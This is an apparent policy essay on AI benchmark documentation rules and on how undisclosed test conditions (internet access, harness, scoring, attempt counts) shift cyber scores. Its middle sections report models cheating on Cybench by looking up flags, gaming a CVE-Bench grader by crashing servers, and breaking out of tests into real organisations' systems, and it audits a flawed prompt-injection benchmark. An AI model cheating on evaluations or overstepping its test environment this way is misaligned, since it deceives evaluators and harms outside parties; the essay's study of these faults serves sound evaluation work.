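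The effect of a rule also depends on who imposes it. Legislators and regulators can fine a company, and a regulator can demand documents that the public never sees. Conferences can reject a paper, which affects academic authors but not a company that publishes its scores only in a system card. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, requires each paper to include a checklist with questions about reproducibility, and authors can answer "no" if they explain why. Since 2025, USENIX Security, a leading security conference, has expected authors to share their code and data or justify not doing so. A large buyer, such as a bank, can ask for a run report before it signs a contract, but other readers may never see the report. Leaderboard operators can refuse to list scores that come without a run report. This takes little effort to enforce, although a well-known developer can easily do without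 the listing.

### What binds developers now

The most detailed requirements come from the European Union. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the main incentive to sign the code is that regulators presume a company following it complies with the Act, which reduces the company's paperwork.

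Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires evaluations to have internal validity (the results are accurate in the test setting), external validity and reproducibility. The chapter's glossary gives examples of how to show each one. A company can support internal validity by disclosing the environment's parameters, keeping test data out of training and rerunning the test under different conditions. For external validity, it can document the environment and how it differs from the real world. It can show reproducibility by having an independent party successfully rerun the test, or by securely giving enough of the data, code and environment to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models.

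Signatories keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and provide it to the AI Office on request. They publish only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

Benchmark scores can also exempt a model from some of these duties. A signatory may skip the public summary and the independent outside evaluation if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin, on suitable lightweight benchmarks. The new model might meet that condition only because it was allowed fewer attempts than the old one on a hacking test.

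The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). When disclosure is voluntary, the company chooses its timing as well as its content. The Yicai article recounts a complaint by Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the Act, that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform.

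California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most capable models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report. Congress could override them. A draft from June would suspend certain state rules for three years, possibly including all three laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) described a Senate draft in September that would also override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

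The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, is the House proposal closest to a documentation mandate. It would require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, undergo an independent audit every year and publish the audit report with redactions (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in committee. Eleven other AI bills or versions of them may be further along, but Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none had reached the House floor.

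| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to comply | Most relevant duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Enforceable since August; signing the code is voluntary | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Valid and reproducible evaluations; records for the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Frontier developers, mainly those with annual revenue above $500 million | Public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role |
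| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework; incident reports |
| Illinois's frontier law | Enacted | Frontier developers | Transparency, safety framework and incident reports |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on size | Model cards, published frameworks and annual audits |
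| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Nobody | Documented test settings and uncertainty |

These rules don't bind someone who only builds a benchmark, so a university can publish a set of hacking tasks with no documentation. The EU code may still affect the university indirectly, because a company that relies on the tasks has to show that its evaluation is valid and may therefore prefer a well-documented benchmark. The California law requires less detail about tests, since a developer can summarise a risk assessment without naming the harness or the number of attempts.

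### Cost and duplicated forms

A developer may already describe a single cyber score in a system card, a research paper, a file for the AI Office and a report under California law. A compulsory benchmark card would add a fifth document with slightly different fields, and someone would have to keep all five consistent. Reuel and colleagues, who want better reporting, argue that requiring evaluators to fill in new forms and checklists repeats the work of model and system cards, and that such documentation has not been widely adopted in the past.

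One proposed alternative is automatic extraction, in which software drafts a documentation card from existing sources and checks the draft for factual consistency. This would remove much of the copying, but a person would still have to review a card with legal force. If the software gets each field right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, about 30% of cards with 18 fields will contain at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁸).

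Extraction also can't supply facts that nobody recorded, and those facts are the main reason to have a mandate. Reuel and colleagues deliberately exclude from their software many steps that rarely appear in published documents, such as pilot runs and commitments made before a test. They want separate records, such as pre-registrations, to cover those steps.

Legislators could reduce duplication more simply by requiring certain facts and accepting any document that contains them. The *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how this might work for safety policies. It draws mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, so that a developer can start from one text instead of two.

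### The burden on small and academic authors

A university group that builds a benchmark usually has no compliance staff, and the International Network notes that outside evaluators often have limited resources. Researchers also get little credit for documentation. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission link poor benchmark documentation partly to the low status of dataset work in machine learning, where building models brings more prestige. A compulsory form would add to this unrewarded work. If some groups stopped building benchmarks as a result, more of the evidence would come from companies' own tests, which would weaken the scrutiny the rule was meant to improve.

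Some authors would also be unable to answer every question. Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. Security benchmarks also often reuse material, in their case old competition exercises, and the people who adapt an exercise may not know how its original authors chose or tested it. They need to be able to write "unknown" without penalty.

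These are good reasons not to impose the duty on every author. A narrower rule would impose it only on those who use a score to support a safety or sales claim. A doctoral student could then publish 40 hacking tasks with a page of instructions. If a security company later advertised that its agent solved 90% of them, the company would have to supply the card and the run report. ISED similarly recommends, in voluntary guidance, that expectations about disclosure be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk.

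The FRONTIER Act uses the developer's size instead, with thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), says it "recognizes that not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". Size is easier to measure than the importance of a claim, but a size threshold would exempt small vendors, which can also mislead customers with a hacking score.

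A company could avoid a claim-based duty by saying less. Instead of "solved 90% of tasks", it could advertise "strong performance on industry benchmarks", which would give readers less information. The rule would therefore also have to cover vague claims and any test a developer relied on when deciding to release a model. Signatories to the EU code already have to keep records of the evaluations it requires for systemic risks, whether or not they advertise the results.

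### Complete paperwork for a bad test

A builder can fill in every field of a documentation card accurately and still have a test that measures the wrong thing. Making the card compulsory might make this worse, because readers may assume that a test with an official form has official approval.

Regulators could not check many cards. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Reuel and colleagues' software alone covers more than 100,000 evaluation results. If each member of the unit worked 1,760 hours a year and spent one hour on each result, the unit would need about 1.6 years to check them all. An hour is also too short to find a subtle fault in a scoring rule.

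Treating a completed card as approval would therefore be a mistake, but a card can include fields that expose some bad tests. For example, τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, rewarded an agent for doing nothing. If a rule had required its builders to report that agent's score, every reader would have seen the problem. Such fields take more work than descriptive ones because someone has to run an extra test, which is another reason to limit the requirement to scores that matter. If the rule covered only 300 results a year, the same 36 people could spend about 200 hours on each, assuming they had no other work.

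### Fields that go out of date or invite gaming

A form suits the kinds of test that existed when it was written. In 2022, most benchmarks for language models were lists of questions, so a compulsory form from that year might have had no field for internet access. The builder of a cyber range could have completed it without mentioning that the system could look up solutions online. Legislation also changes slowly. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that some of its rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027. By comparison, OpenAI reported a perfect score on ExploitBench about four months after its release.

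Fixed definitions are also easy to exploit. If developers must report the number of attempts on a form, one can design a harness that lets the agent fail, clear its notes and start again 20 times within a single attempt as defined on the form. Reporting "one attempt" would then be technically correct but very misleading.

A "comply or explain" rule is more flexible because the builder can either give the standard information or say why it does not fit and what to use instead. The EU code is partly flexible in this way. It sets validity and reproducibility as aims, gives examples of how to show them, and expects signatories to be able to justify their choice of method to the AI Office, so a new kind of test doesn't require a new law. AEI considers compulsory transparency a better starting point than prescriptive rules, because the technology changes so fast that such rules would soon be out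 of date.

The main danger of a comply-or-explain rule is stock explanations. If "withheld for security reasons" is always acceptable, a developer can write it in every field. A stricter version would require a separate reason for each field and the name of an outside body that has seen the missing information. A developer could easily justify withholding an exploit, but not the number of attempts.

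### Trade secrets and legal liability

A good harness can take months to develop, and a rival could copy parts of it from a detailed description. This justifies keeping the code and prompts private, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the basic test conditions, because a rival would learn almost nothing about how the harness works from "five attempts, 300 turns, no internet access". The redaction provisions in the EU code and the FRONTIER Act already allow for this difference.

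Liability is harder to deal with. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that defends networks, and the agent's card says that the test contained no encrypted traffic. A customer suffers an attack hidden in encrypted traffic. The customer's lawyers could use the card to argue that the company knew about the gap, and a duty of care like the one in the Senate draft might strengthen their case. A cautious legal department would prefer a vague entry such as "realistic traffic", so a compulsory card could be less informative than a voluntary one written by engineers.

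Legislators could reduce this incentive by penalising false or missing statements and preventing courts from treating a disclosed defect as sufficient proof of negligence. But they would have to limit that protection. A company that knows its test missed a common kind of attack, and still sells the product as a defence against it, should not escape liability because it disclosed the gap.

### Short benchmark lifetimes

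The number of benchmarks is growing quickly, and many are useful only briefly. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey of AI safety benchmarks in which about 46% dated from 2023 and another 15 datasets appeared in the first two months of 2024. If authors had to keep every card accurate indefinitely, they would spend more and more time documenting tests that are no longer used.

Expiry dates would avoid most of this work. The duty to update a card could end when the builder retires the benchmark, or after two years if nobody is using new scores to support a claim. Evaluation Cards already have an optional field that shows whether a benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded. The old card should stay available because researchers use old scores to measure progress, but keeping a short document takes far less work than updating it. A company that wanted to cite a new score on an expired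 benchmark would first have to confirm that the environment still worked as the card described.

The mandate could also expire. The June draft in Congress would end its override of state laws after three years unless Congress renewed it. A documentation rule with the same limit would force legislators to ask whether anyone had used the cards. But developers might do the minimum and wait for the rule to lapse, so three years of poor cards would not prove that a permanent rule would fail.

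### Costs and benefits in two cases

Suppose a university group builds a benchmark of 40 web hacking tasks. Writing the card takes 15 hours. The card requires proof that each task can be solved, so the group also spends 20 hours running reference solutions, at half an hour per task. Four revisions over two years take two hours each. The documentation takes 43 hours in total, about a week of one person's time.

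The reference solutions show that four tasks are broken. If ten outside teams use the benchmark, and each would have needed eight hours to discover this, the card saves them a total of 80 hours. If nobody uses the benchmark, most of the effort of documenting it is wasted.

This uncertainty is the best argument for a trigger. Suppose one university benchmark in 20 ever supports a safety or sales claim. Requiring a full card for all 20 would take 860 hours. A lighter rule could require every group to spend three hours recording the version, the task dates and the tasks it dropped, because these facts are hard to reconstruct later. Only the benchmark behind a claim would need a full card. This would take 103 hours in total, 60 for the records and 43 for the card. The company making the claim could pay for the full card, although it might have to do the work itself if the students who built the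 benchmark had left.

Suppose a large developer has 12 private cyber tests and cites them in its decisions to release models. Writing the 12 benchmark cards takes 480 hours, at 40 hours each. Each release also needs 12 run reports, at five hours each, and 100 hours of legal and security review. With four releases a year, the first-year total is 1,120 hours, or $168,000 at $150 an hour. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one general-reasoning benchmark, so a company of that size could afford this documentation.

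The delay may matter more to the developer than the cost. Staff can write the run reports during the tests, but the review has to wait for the results and would take four people about three working days. A developer that has signed the EU code would have less extra work, because it already has to keep detailed descriptions of its systemic-risk evaluations. To make a public card for those tests, it would mainly have to decide what to remove.

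The private suite's cards are more likely to be useful than the university's, because each supports a decision that affects the public. They might show that three of the tests ran with half the usual attempt budget, or that the developer chose its danger threshold after seeing the results. But nobody outside the company can run the private suite to find mistakes in its cards, as they can with the university's tasks. A mandate for private tests therefore also needs someone with access to check the entries, and the 1,120 hours do not include that person's time.

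## How much undisclosed conditions change a score

Documentation is worth the effort only if the details it provides would change what readers conclude. If a model scored about the same with or without internet access, and across different harnesses, a report could omit those conditions with little loss to readers.

The effect of an undisclosed condition depends partly on whether the models being compared shared it. Suppose model A scores 10 points higher than model B under the same conditions, and internet access adds 15 points to either score. If one laboratory tests both models online and doesn't say so, both scores are too high, but A still leads by 10 points. If A's developer tests offline and B's developer tests online, B appears to lead by 5. A shared condition reverses the order only if it helps the weaker model more than the stronger one, by more than the gap between them. Readers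 who compare two companies' system cards can't assume that the conditions were shared.

### Looking up answers on Cybench

The most detailed evidence on internet access comes from *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode. The study gave 22 models the same harness, which included a command line, Python and a web search tool. Each model attempted 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks once under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the model not to search online for the flag or the solution, or to read the flag from the test's own files. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

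The researchers audited all 1,518 resulting runs. A language model read each transcript, and a program searched it for suspicious commands and queries. The language model then reviewed the runs where the two results differed, and a person settled the remaining cases. The researchers counted it as cheating if an agent searched for a published solution or looked for the flag on its own machine instead of attacking the target.

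Under the baseline prompt, the models passed 210 of 506 runs, or 41.5%. The audit found signs of cheating in 78 of those passes. Counting them as failures lowers the rate to 26.1%. All but one of the models cheated at least once.

The 15-point gap overstates how much cheating raised the scores, because a model that looked up an answer might have solved the task anyway. Results under the standard prompt, which tells models not to cheat, allow a better estimate. One model's run under that prompt was invalid. The other 21 passed 42.4% of their baseline runs, with or without cheating, and 36.0% of their standard runs without cheating. This comparison suggests cheating added about 6 points to the average score. The estimate is rough because the instruction may change a model's behaviour in other ways, and some models ignored it.

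The effect varied greatly between models, as the results for seven of them show. Each figure is a number of tasks out of 23.

| Model | All passes, baseline | Clean passes, baseline | Clean passes, standard prompt | Clean passes, severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
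| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each have ten passes under the baseline prompt, but only two of GPT-5.4's were clean, against nine of Gemini's. Opus 4.8, the newest Opus model in the table, has seven fewer clean passes than Opus 4.6, the oldest, under the baseline prompt but eight more under the standard one. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance, so chance alone probably doesn't explain such a large swing. It remains possible, because the 22 models form 231 pairs and a few of those will show large swings at random.

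The ranking of these models depended on the wording of one instruction and on whether the tester counted passes obtained by cheating, even though all the models had the same tasks, tools and internet access. A report that states only "Cybench, internet access enabled" omits the instruction and how the tester scored those passes.

A rule against cheating also doesn't eliminate it. Runs with improper web searches fell from 161 at baseline to 25 with the severe prompt, but runs in which a model probed its own machine for the flag rose from 15 to 20. Eight models still passed at least once by cheating.

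### NIST's much lower estimate

CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, had looked for the same behaviour in its own past evaluations and found much less of it. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, sort the cases into two categories. In solution contamination, a model finds information that improperly reveals the answer, such as an online walkthrough. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to earn credit without doing the intended task.

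Contamination produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs, and grader gaming produced one in at least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. The CVE-Bench task was to exploit a particular vulnerability, but some models flooded the server with data until it stopped responding, and the scoring program accepted this. Cutting off internet access would not have prevented it.

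The Dreadnode figure of 37.1% (78 of 210 passes) is more than a hundred times CAISI's 0.3%, but CAISI divided by all logs, including failures. Dividing Dreadnode's 78 by all 506 runs gives 15.4%, which is still about fifty times CAISI's figure. There are several possible explanations for the remaining gap.

CAISI counted a run only if cheating led to the solution and a person had confirmed it, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass in which the model had searched for the challenge by name, even if it found nothing useful and then solved the task honestly. CAISI's method may also have missed cases. According to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three language models scored each transcript, and CAISI reported only detections with an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10. The 0.3% also leaves out many failed attempts that CAISI saw. CAISI reports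 that every model in one of its analyses tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded.

The models differ too. CAISI's logs came from 11 models, several of them from 2024, and only GPT-5 and o3 found answers online. Almost all of Dreadnode's models are newer. The one model in both sets, DeepSeek's R1-0528, never cheated successfully in either, but it also passed none of Dreadnode's baseline tasks, so it can't help explain the gap.

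The tools probably mattered as well. CAISI's agents had to fetch web pages with command-line or Python tools, while Dreadnode's had a purpose-built search tool. A model is more likely to search the web when it has a tool for doing so.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest another explanation, that other evaluators' prompts may already discourage cheating. This does not fit CAISI, which admits in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its Cybench prompt had no rule against looking up flags or walkthroughs.

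Definitions, models and tools are therefore the most likely causes, though neither study varied them one at a time. Applying CAISI's rule to Dreadnode's transcripts would be an easy way to measure the effect of the definition.

Other evidence suggests that the high figure is not unique to Dreadnode. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traced how six models obtained their flags on four sets of hacking tasks. The median share of flags obtained by a genuine attack was 62% on Cybench, against 81% and 86% on two of the other sets. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on its cyber tests at least some of the time, with no clear relationship to ability. AISI says that, as far as it knows, its published scores are not inflated, because staff read the transcripts by hand before publication. Two testers could therefore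 give the same model the same test, get the same behaviour, and publish different scores because only one of them checked for cheating.

Internet access can also raise a score legitimately. CAISI saw models use it to install software, read documentation and consult a database of factored numbers for cryptography tasks. CAISI now allows software installation and access to a list of approved sites in cyber tests, and runs its coding tests fully offline. It had previously run the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified online while other evaluators ran it offline, and discovered the difference only by reading their transcripts.

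### The harness in coding tests

Most research on harnesses uses coding tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim, that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between models of about equal capability. The study ran three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with two runs of each combination. The minimal harness had no way to recover from errors. The improved one retried failed commands and condensed the model's notes, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

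| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model ranks first in one column. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. Much of that ratio comes from the design, since Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a leaderboard and built harnesses that were very different. They say the ratio is not universal.

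They also count six reversals in the models' order across nine comparisons, the maximum possible with three harnesses. This is weak evidence, because six reversals would occur about 47% of the time if the three models were equally good and chance alone decided their order in each harness. The better evidence is that every model scored 8.5 to 13 points higher with the full harness than with the minimal one.

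Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found smaller differences. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from another coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench Pro. Each model's pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. However, tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

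These results conflict less than they seem to. Vats and Golev compared three finished products, all of which presumably handle errors somehow, while Zhang and colleagues included a harness deliberately left without error handling. The difference in tokens can also change scores. Suppose one harness needs 100,000 tokens to solve a task and another needs 4 million. Both succeed if there is no limit, but only the first succeeds if the limit is 2 million tokens per task. If a report gives the token limit but not the harness, readers cannot tell whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because it ran out of tokens.

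*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. None of the benchmarks concerns cybersecurity, because the team found such benchmarks hard to integrate. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a specialised harness and 34% in a general one, according to leaderboard results that Zhang and colleagues cite. GPT-5 scored 46% in the specialised harness and 12% in the general one.

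Sonnet leads GPT-5 by 22 points in both harnesses. A reader who saw only Sonnet's score from the general harness and GPT-5's from the specialised one would think GPT-5 led by 12. When two reports don't disclose their harnesses, comparing their scores can therefore reverse a large lead, even if both harnesses rank the models in the same order.

Sometimes a harness suits one model better than another. In a web-browsing test, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in a harness called Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. They also cite two runs on that test that differed by two points in accuracy but ninefold in cost, $1,577 against $171. The runs used different models as well as different harnesses, so the cost difference can't be attributed to the harness alone.

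*How good is your harness?* tries to separate the effects of the harness and the model statistically on a third coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0. It estimates that choosing the best harness improves scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses work better with some models. This seems a fairer summary of the coding evidence than the ratio of 7.8.

A harness can hide differences between models too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares harnesses that leave more or fewer decisions to the model. When the harness carried out every critical step, average scores were highest and the models tied, but differences appeared once the models had to do the work. A tie between two models is therefore hard to interpret unless the report describes what the harness did for them.

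### The harness in security tests

There are fewer security results, but they support the same conclusion. CAIBench's attack-and-defence exercises, described earlier, did not separate the effects of the model and the harness, but two later studies held the model fixed.

*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) tested GPT-5 in three general coding agents on 104 web hacking tasks from the security company XBOW. Each agent attempted the full set twice, with the same scoring rule and the same limit of $0.75 per task.

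| Harness | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Solved both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 |

In the first pass, Codex solved 12 or 13 more tasks than the others, a statistically significant lead of about 12 percentage points. Pi's result fell by 12 tasks between passes, so Codex's lead over Pi would be 12 or 24 tasks depending on which Pi pass someone published. The attempt budget also matters, since OpenCode solved 67 tasks with two attempts, close to the 70 Codex solved with one.

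Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, tested five harnesses on 33 Cybench tasks. The harnesses solved between seven and 15 tasks (21% to 45%). The lowest score came from CAI, which stops after 100 turns or $10, so a smaller budget may explain part of the gap. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplies the model they used and has an interest in showing that harnesses matter.

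Claude Code and Codex tied for first, solving 15 tasks each. The published totals imply that they solved the same 15, including all seven that CAI solved. But Claude Code used about a billion input tokens, about three times as many as Codex. Someone who reads only the score would think the two harnesses were equivalent and miss a difference that matters to anyone paying for the tokens.

Both studies probably overstate the effect for today's strongest models. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose a moderately capable model because a stronger one would have solved the easy tasks in any harness. Epoch AI also concludes that harnesses matter most for weaker models.

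Neither study tested each of several models with several harnesses, so there is still no good estimate of how often putting two models on the same harness would reverse their ranking on security tasks. The results show that comparing scores from different harnesses is unreliable, because the same model's scores can differ by 12 to 24 points.

The harness can affect what a model attacks far more than whether it succeeds. After its models broke out of a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often its models compromise systems outside their task. Gertler and colleagues recount preliminary experiments in which the rate could be more than 100 times lower with OpenAI's product harness and system prompt than with its research set-up. OpenAI changed the harness and system prompt together, so the share of the difference due to the harness is unknown. A safety score from either set-up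 would be a very poor guide to behaviour in the other.

### Faults that the testers had not noticed

A tester can disclose only the conditions they know about. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a prompt-injection benchmark that hides the attacker's instructions in emails, files and databases. The test software inserted a hidden instruction only if the description of its location matched one of four fixed phrases. The descriptions for 39 of the 43 attacks did not match, so the agent never received those attacks, but the software still counted them as attack trials.

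The scoring was faulty too. The software recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. If the user asked for one database query and the attacker wanted another, an agent that ran only the user's query counted as compromised.

Shaw measured the effect of this rule by scoring the same 258 recorded runs twice. The attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time under the old rule and 1.2% of the time under a corrected rule, which checks what the agent did with the tool.

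The attack success rate for one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from a reported 62.8% to 0% in the corrected test. This comparison is less clean because the corrected test changes both the attacks delivered and how they are scored. A result of 0 in 43 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, and Shaw warns against reading it as proof that the model is safe. The original figure made the model look alarmingly vulnerable, but in the corrected test no attacks succeeded against it and one of 43 succeeded against a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so the test provides no evidence that either is safer.

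Another small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, could not use the tools at all. Attacks on a model like this nearly always fail, so it could top a ranking of resistance to injection. Shaw sensibly reports its security as unmeasurable.

This is one researcher's audit of a single benchmark, so it shows how wrong a score can be but not how often that happens. A reader who saw the scoring rule written down might have spotted the problem with shared tools, but the builders could not have listed the undelivered attacks on a card because they did not know about them. Someone had to compare the test's code and data to find them. Records of individual runs might have revealed the fault sooner, but the benchmark kept none.

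The network incidents of 2026 had a similar cause. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests knew that the supposedly offline machines had internet access. Anthropic discovered this when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI's incident. In six of those runs, across three incidents, a model had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The same firm had built the tests involved in all four incidents.

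The six runs in which a model intruded into real systems, out of 141,006, would barely change an average score. But Anthropic's account does not include a figure for runs in which a model used the internet connection to look up an answer. The set-up may also have lowered some scores, since in several of the six runs the model had trouble reaching its intended target. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the company halted cyber tests that could reach the internet while it reviewed its infrastructure. Scores on the same benchmark from before and after that review may therefore come from different network conditions.

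Live internet access can be a legitimate test condition. AISI deliberately enabled it in 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges because a human attacker would have it. AISI disclosed this, so readers can account for it when they interpret the results.

### Omissions that reverse a ranking

The table sorts the omissions by what they can do to the order of two models.

| Undisclosed condition | Both models shared it | The models did not share it |
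|---|---|---|
| Rule on looking up answers, and whether cheated passes count | Can reverse the order, because models respond very differently to the rule | Can reverse it |
| Harness | Can reverse the order of close models; the evidence comes from coding and web tasks | Can reverse a lead of 20 points |
| Delivery of attacks and test of success, in injection tests | Can create or erase a large gap | Can create or erase a large gap |
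| Tokens or cost per solved task | Order unchanged unless a limit cuts runs short | The same |
| Prompt wording and temperature, in simple question-and-answer tests | Mostly blurs the scores | Mostly blurs the scores |

The number of attempts allowed per task can reverse a ranking, because extra attempts help a model that solves different tasks on different tries more than one that always solves the same tasks.

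The last row comes from a test by Epoch AI, which varied the prompt and temperature for one open model on 198 science questions. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, no wider than the range Epoch AI got by repeating the same settings. The Dreadnode results show that prompts matter more in tests of agents, so this finding does not apply to security tasks.

Epoch AI also found that the company serving an open model can affect its score more than any other part of the access route. Some providers cut answers short or returned errors, which the test marked as failures. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between two ways of connecting to its own model. If both models in a comparison had reliable connections, not disclosing how they were accessed only makes the result less precise. Otherwise, the comparison can rank them in the wrong order. This risk is greater for new models because providers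 take time to fix their bugs.

None of these studies varied a cyber range's defenders, credentials or reset policy. These conditions change what an attacker has to do, so they could well affect scores more than the harness does, but nobody has measured whether they change how models rank or only make the test harder for every model. The argument for disclosing them therefore rests on reasoning, not on experiments like those that now support disclosing network rules, harness and scoring.

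A large gap between two models' scores can be meaningful even when reports omit many of the test conditions. No harness effect in the security studies is big enough to explain one model solving 90% of a set of hacking tasks and another solving 20%. But the choice of harness alone changed GPT-5's score by more than 10 points. When two companies' reports differ by 10 points, readers have little basis for saying which model is better unless both reports state the harness, the rules on internet access and the number of attempts.

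## What outsiders can check when the environment stays closed

A company that keeps its hacking test secret can still publish the conditions of the test, but readers have to decide whether to believe the description. The company may be mistaken about its own test, as Anthropic was about the machines it thought were offline, or the test may contain broken tasks that nobody outside can see. Outsiders can check some of this without a copy of the environment.

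### Who gets which details

ISED recommends openness by default and distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand the results. Trusted actors, such as governments, evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. The developer of the tested system may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to fix them. Giving these groups different amounts of detail is called tiered disclosure.

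An evaluator who withholds a dataset should publish how they created and validated it, with enough metadata for readers to assess the results and possibly synthetic examples. For jailbreak tests, ISED also recommends withholding any part of the metrics or protocol that could help an attacker, and describing the rest so that nobody can work out the prompts. It calls for evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, whatever else they withhold.

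A simple scale, in which each audience sees everything the previous one saw and a little more, doesn't suit hacking tests. A developer needs the successful prompts from a jailbreak test so that it can block them, but if it received the tasks of a hacking test, it could train on them. Developers should therefore see less of the tasks than a government institute does, and more of what their own model did.

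Security tests also produce information for the maintainers of the software under attack, who are not on ISED's list. In Irregular's test, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in mobile devices. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the affected parties and has published only general descriptions, because deployed systems may still contain some of them.

Tiered disclosure determines who receives information, but it doesn't show that the information is correct. If a government institute receives the machine images of a cyber range and publishes nothing, the public learns nothing. The institute has to state what it checked, what it found and what it did not examine.

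### Metadata and sample tasks

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) describes SRE-Bench, a private test, in the way ISED recommends. It tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form alone. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs, which average 16,900 lines of code, and 44 techniques that make programs harder to analyse. From these they produced 262 program files and 1,572 tasks with fixed grading rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of five models, fully solved 31.5% of the files.

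Readers can use these counts to judge how precise the score is. If the 262 files were independent, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points. But the files are variants of only 19 programs. If success depended entirely on the program, the effective sample size would be 19 and the standard error about 11 points. The true figure is probably in between, so a reader who knew only the number of files would overestimate the precision.

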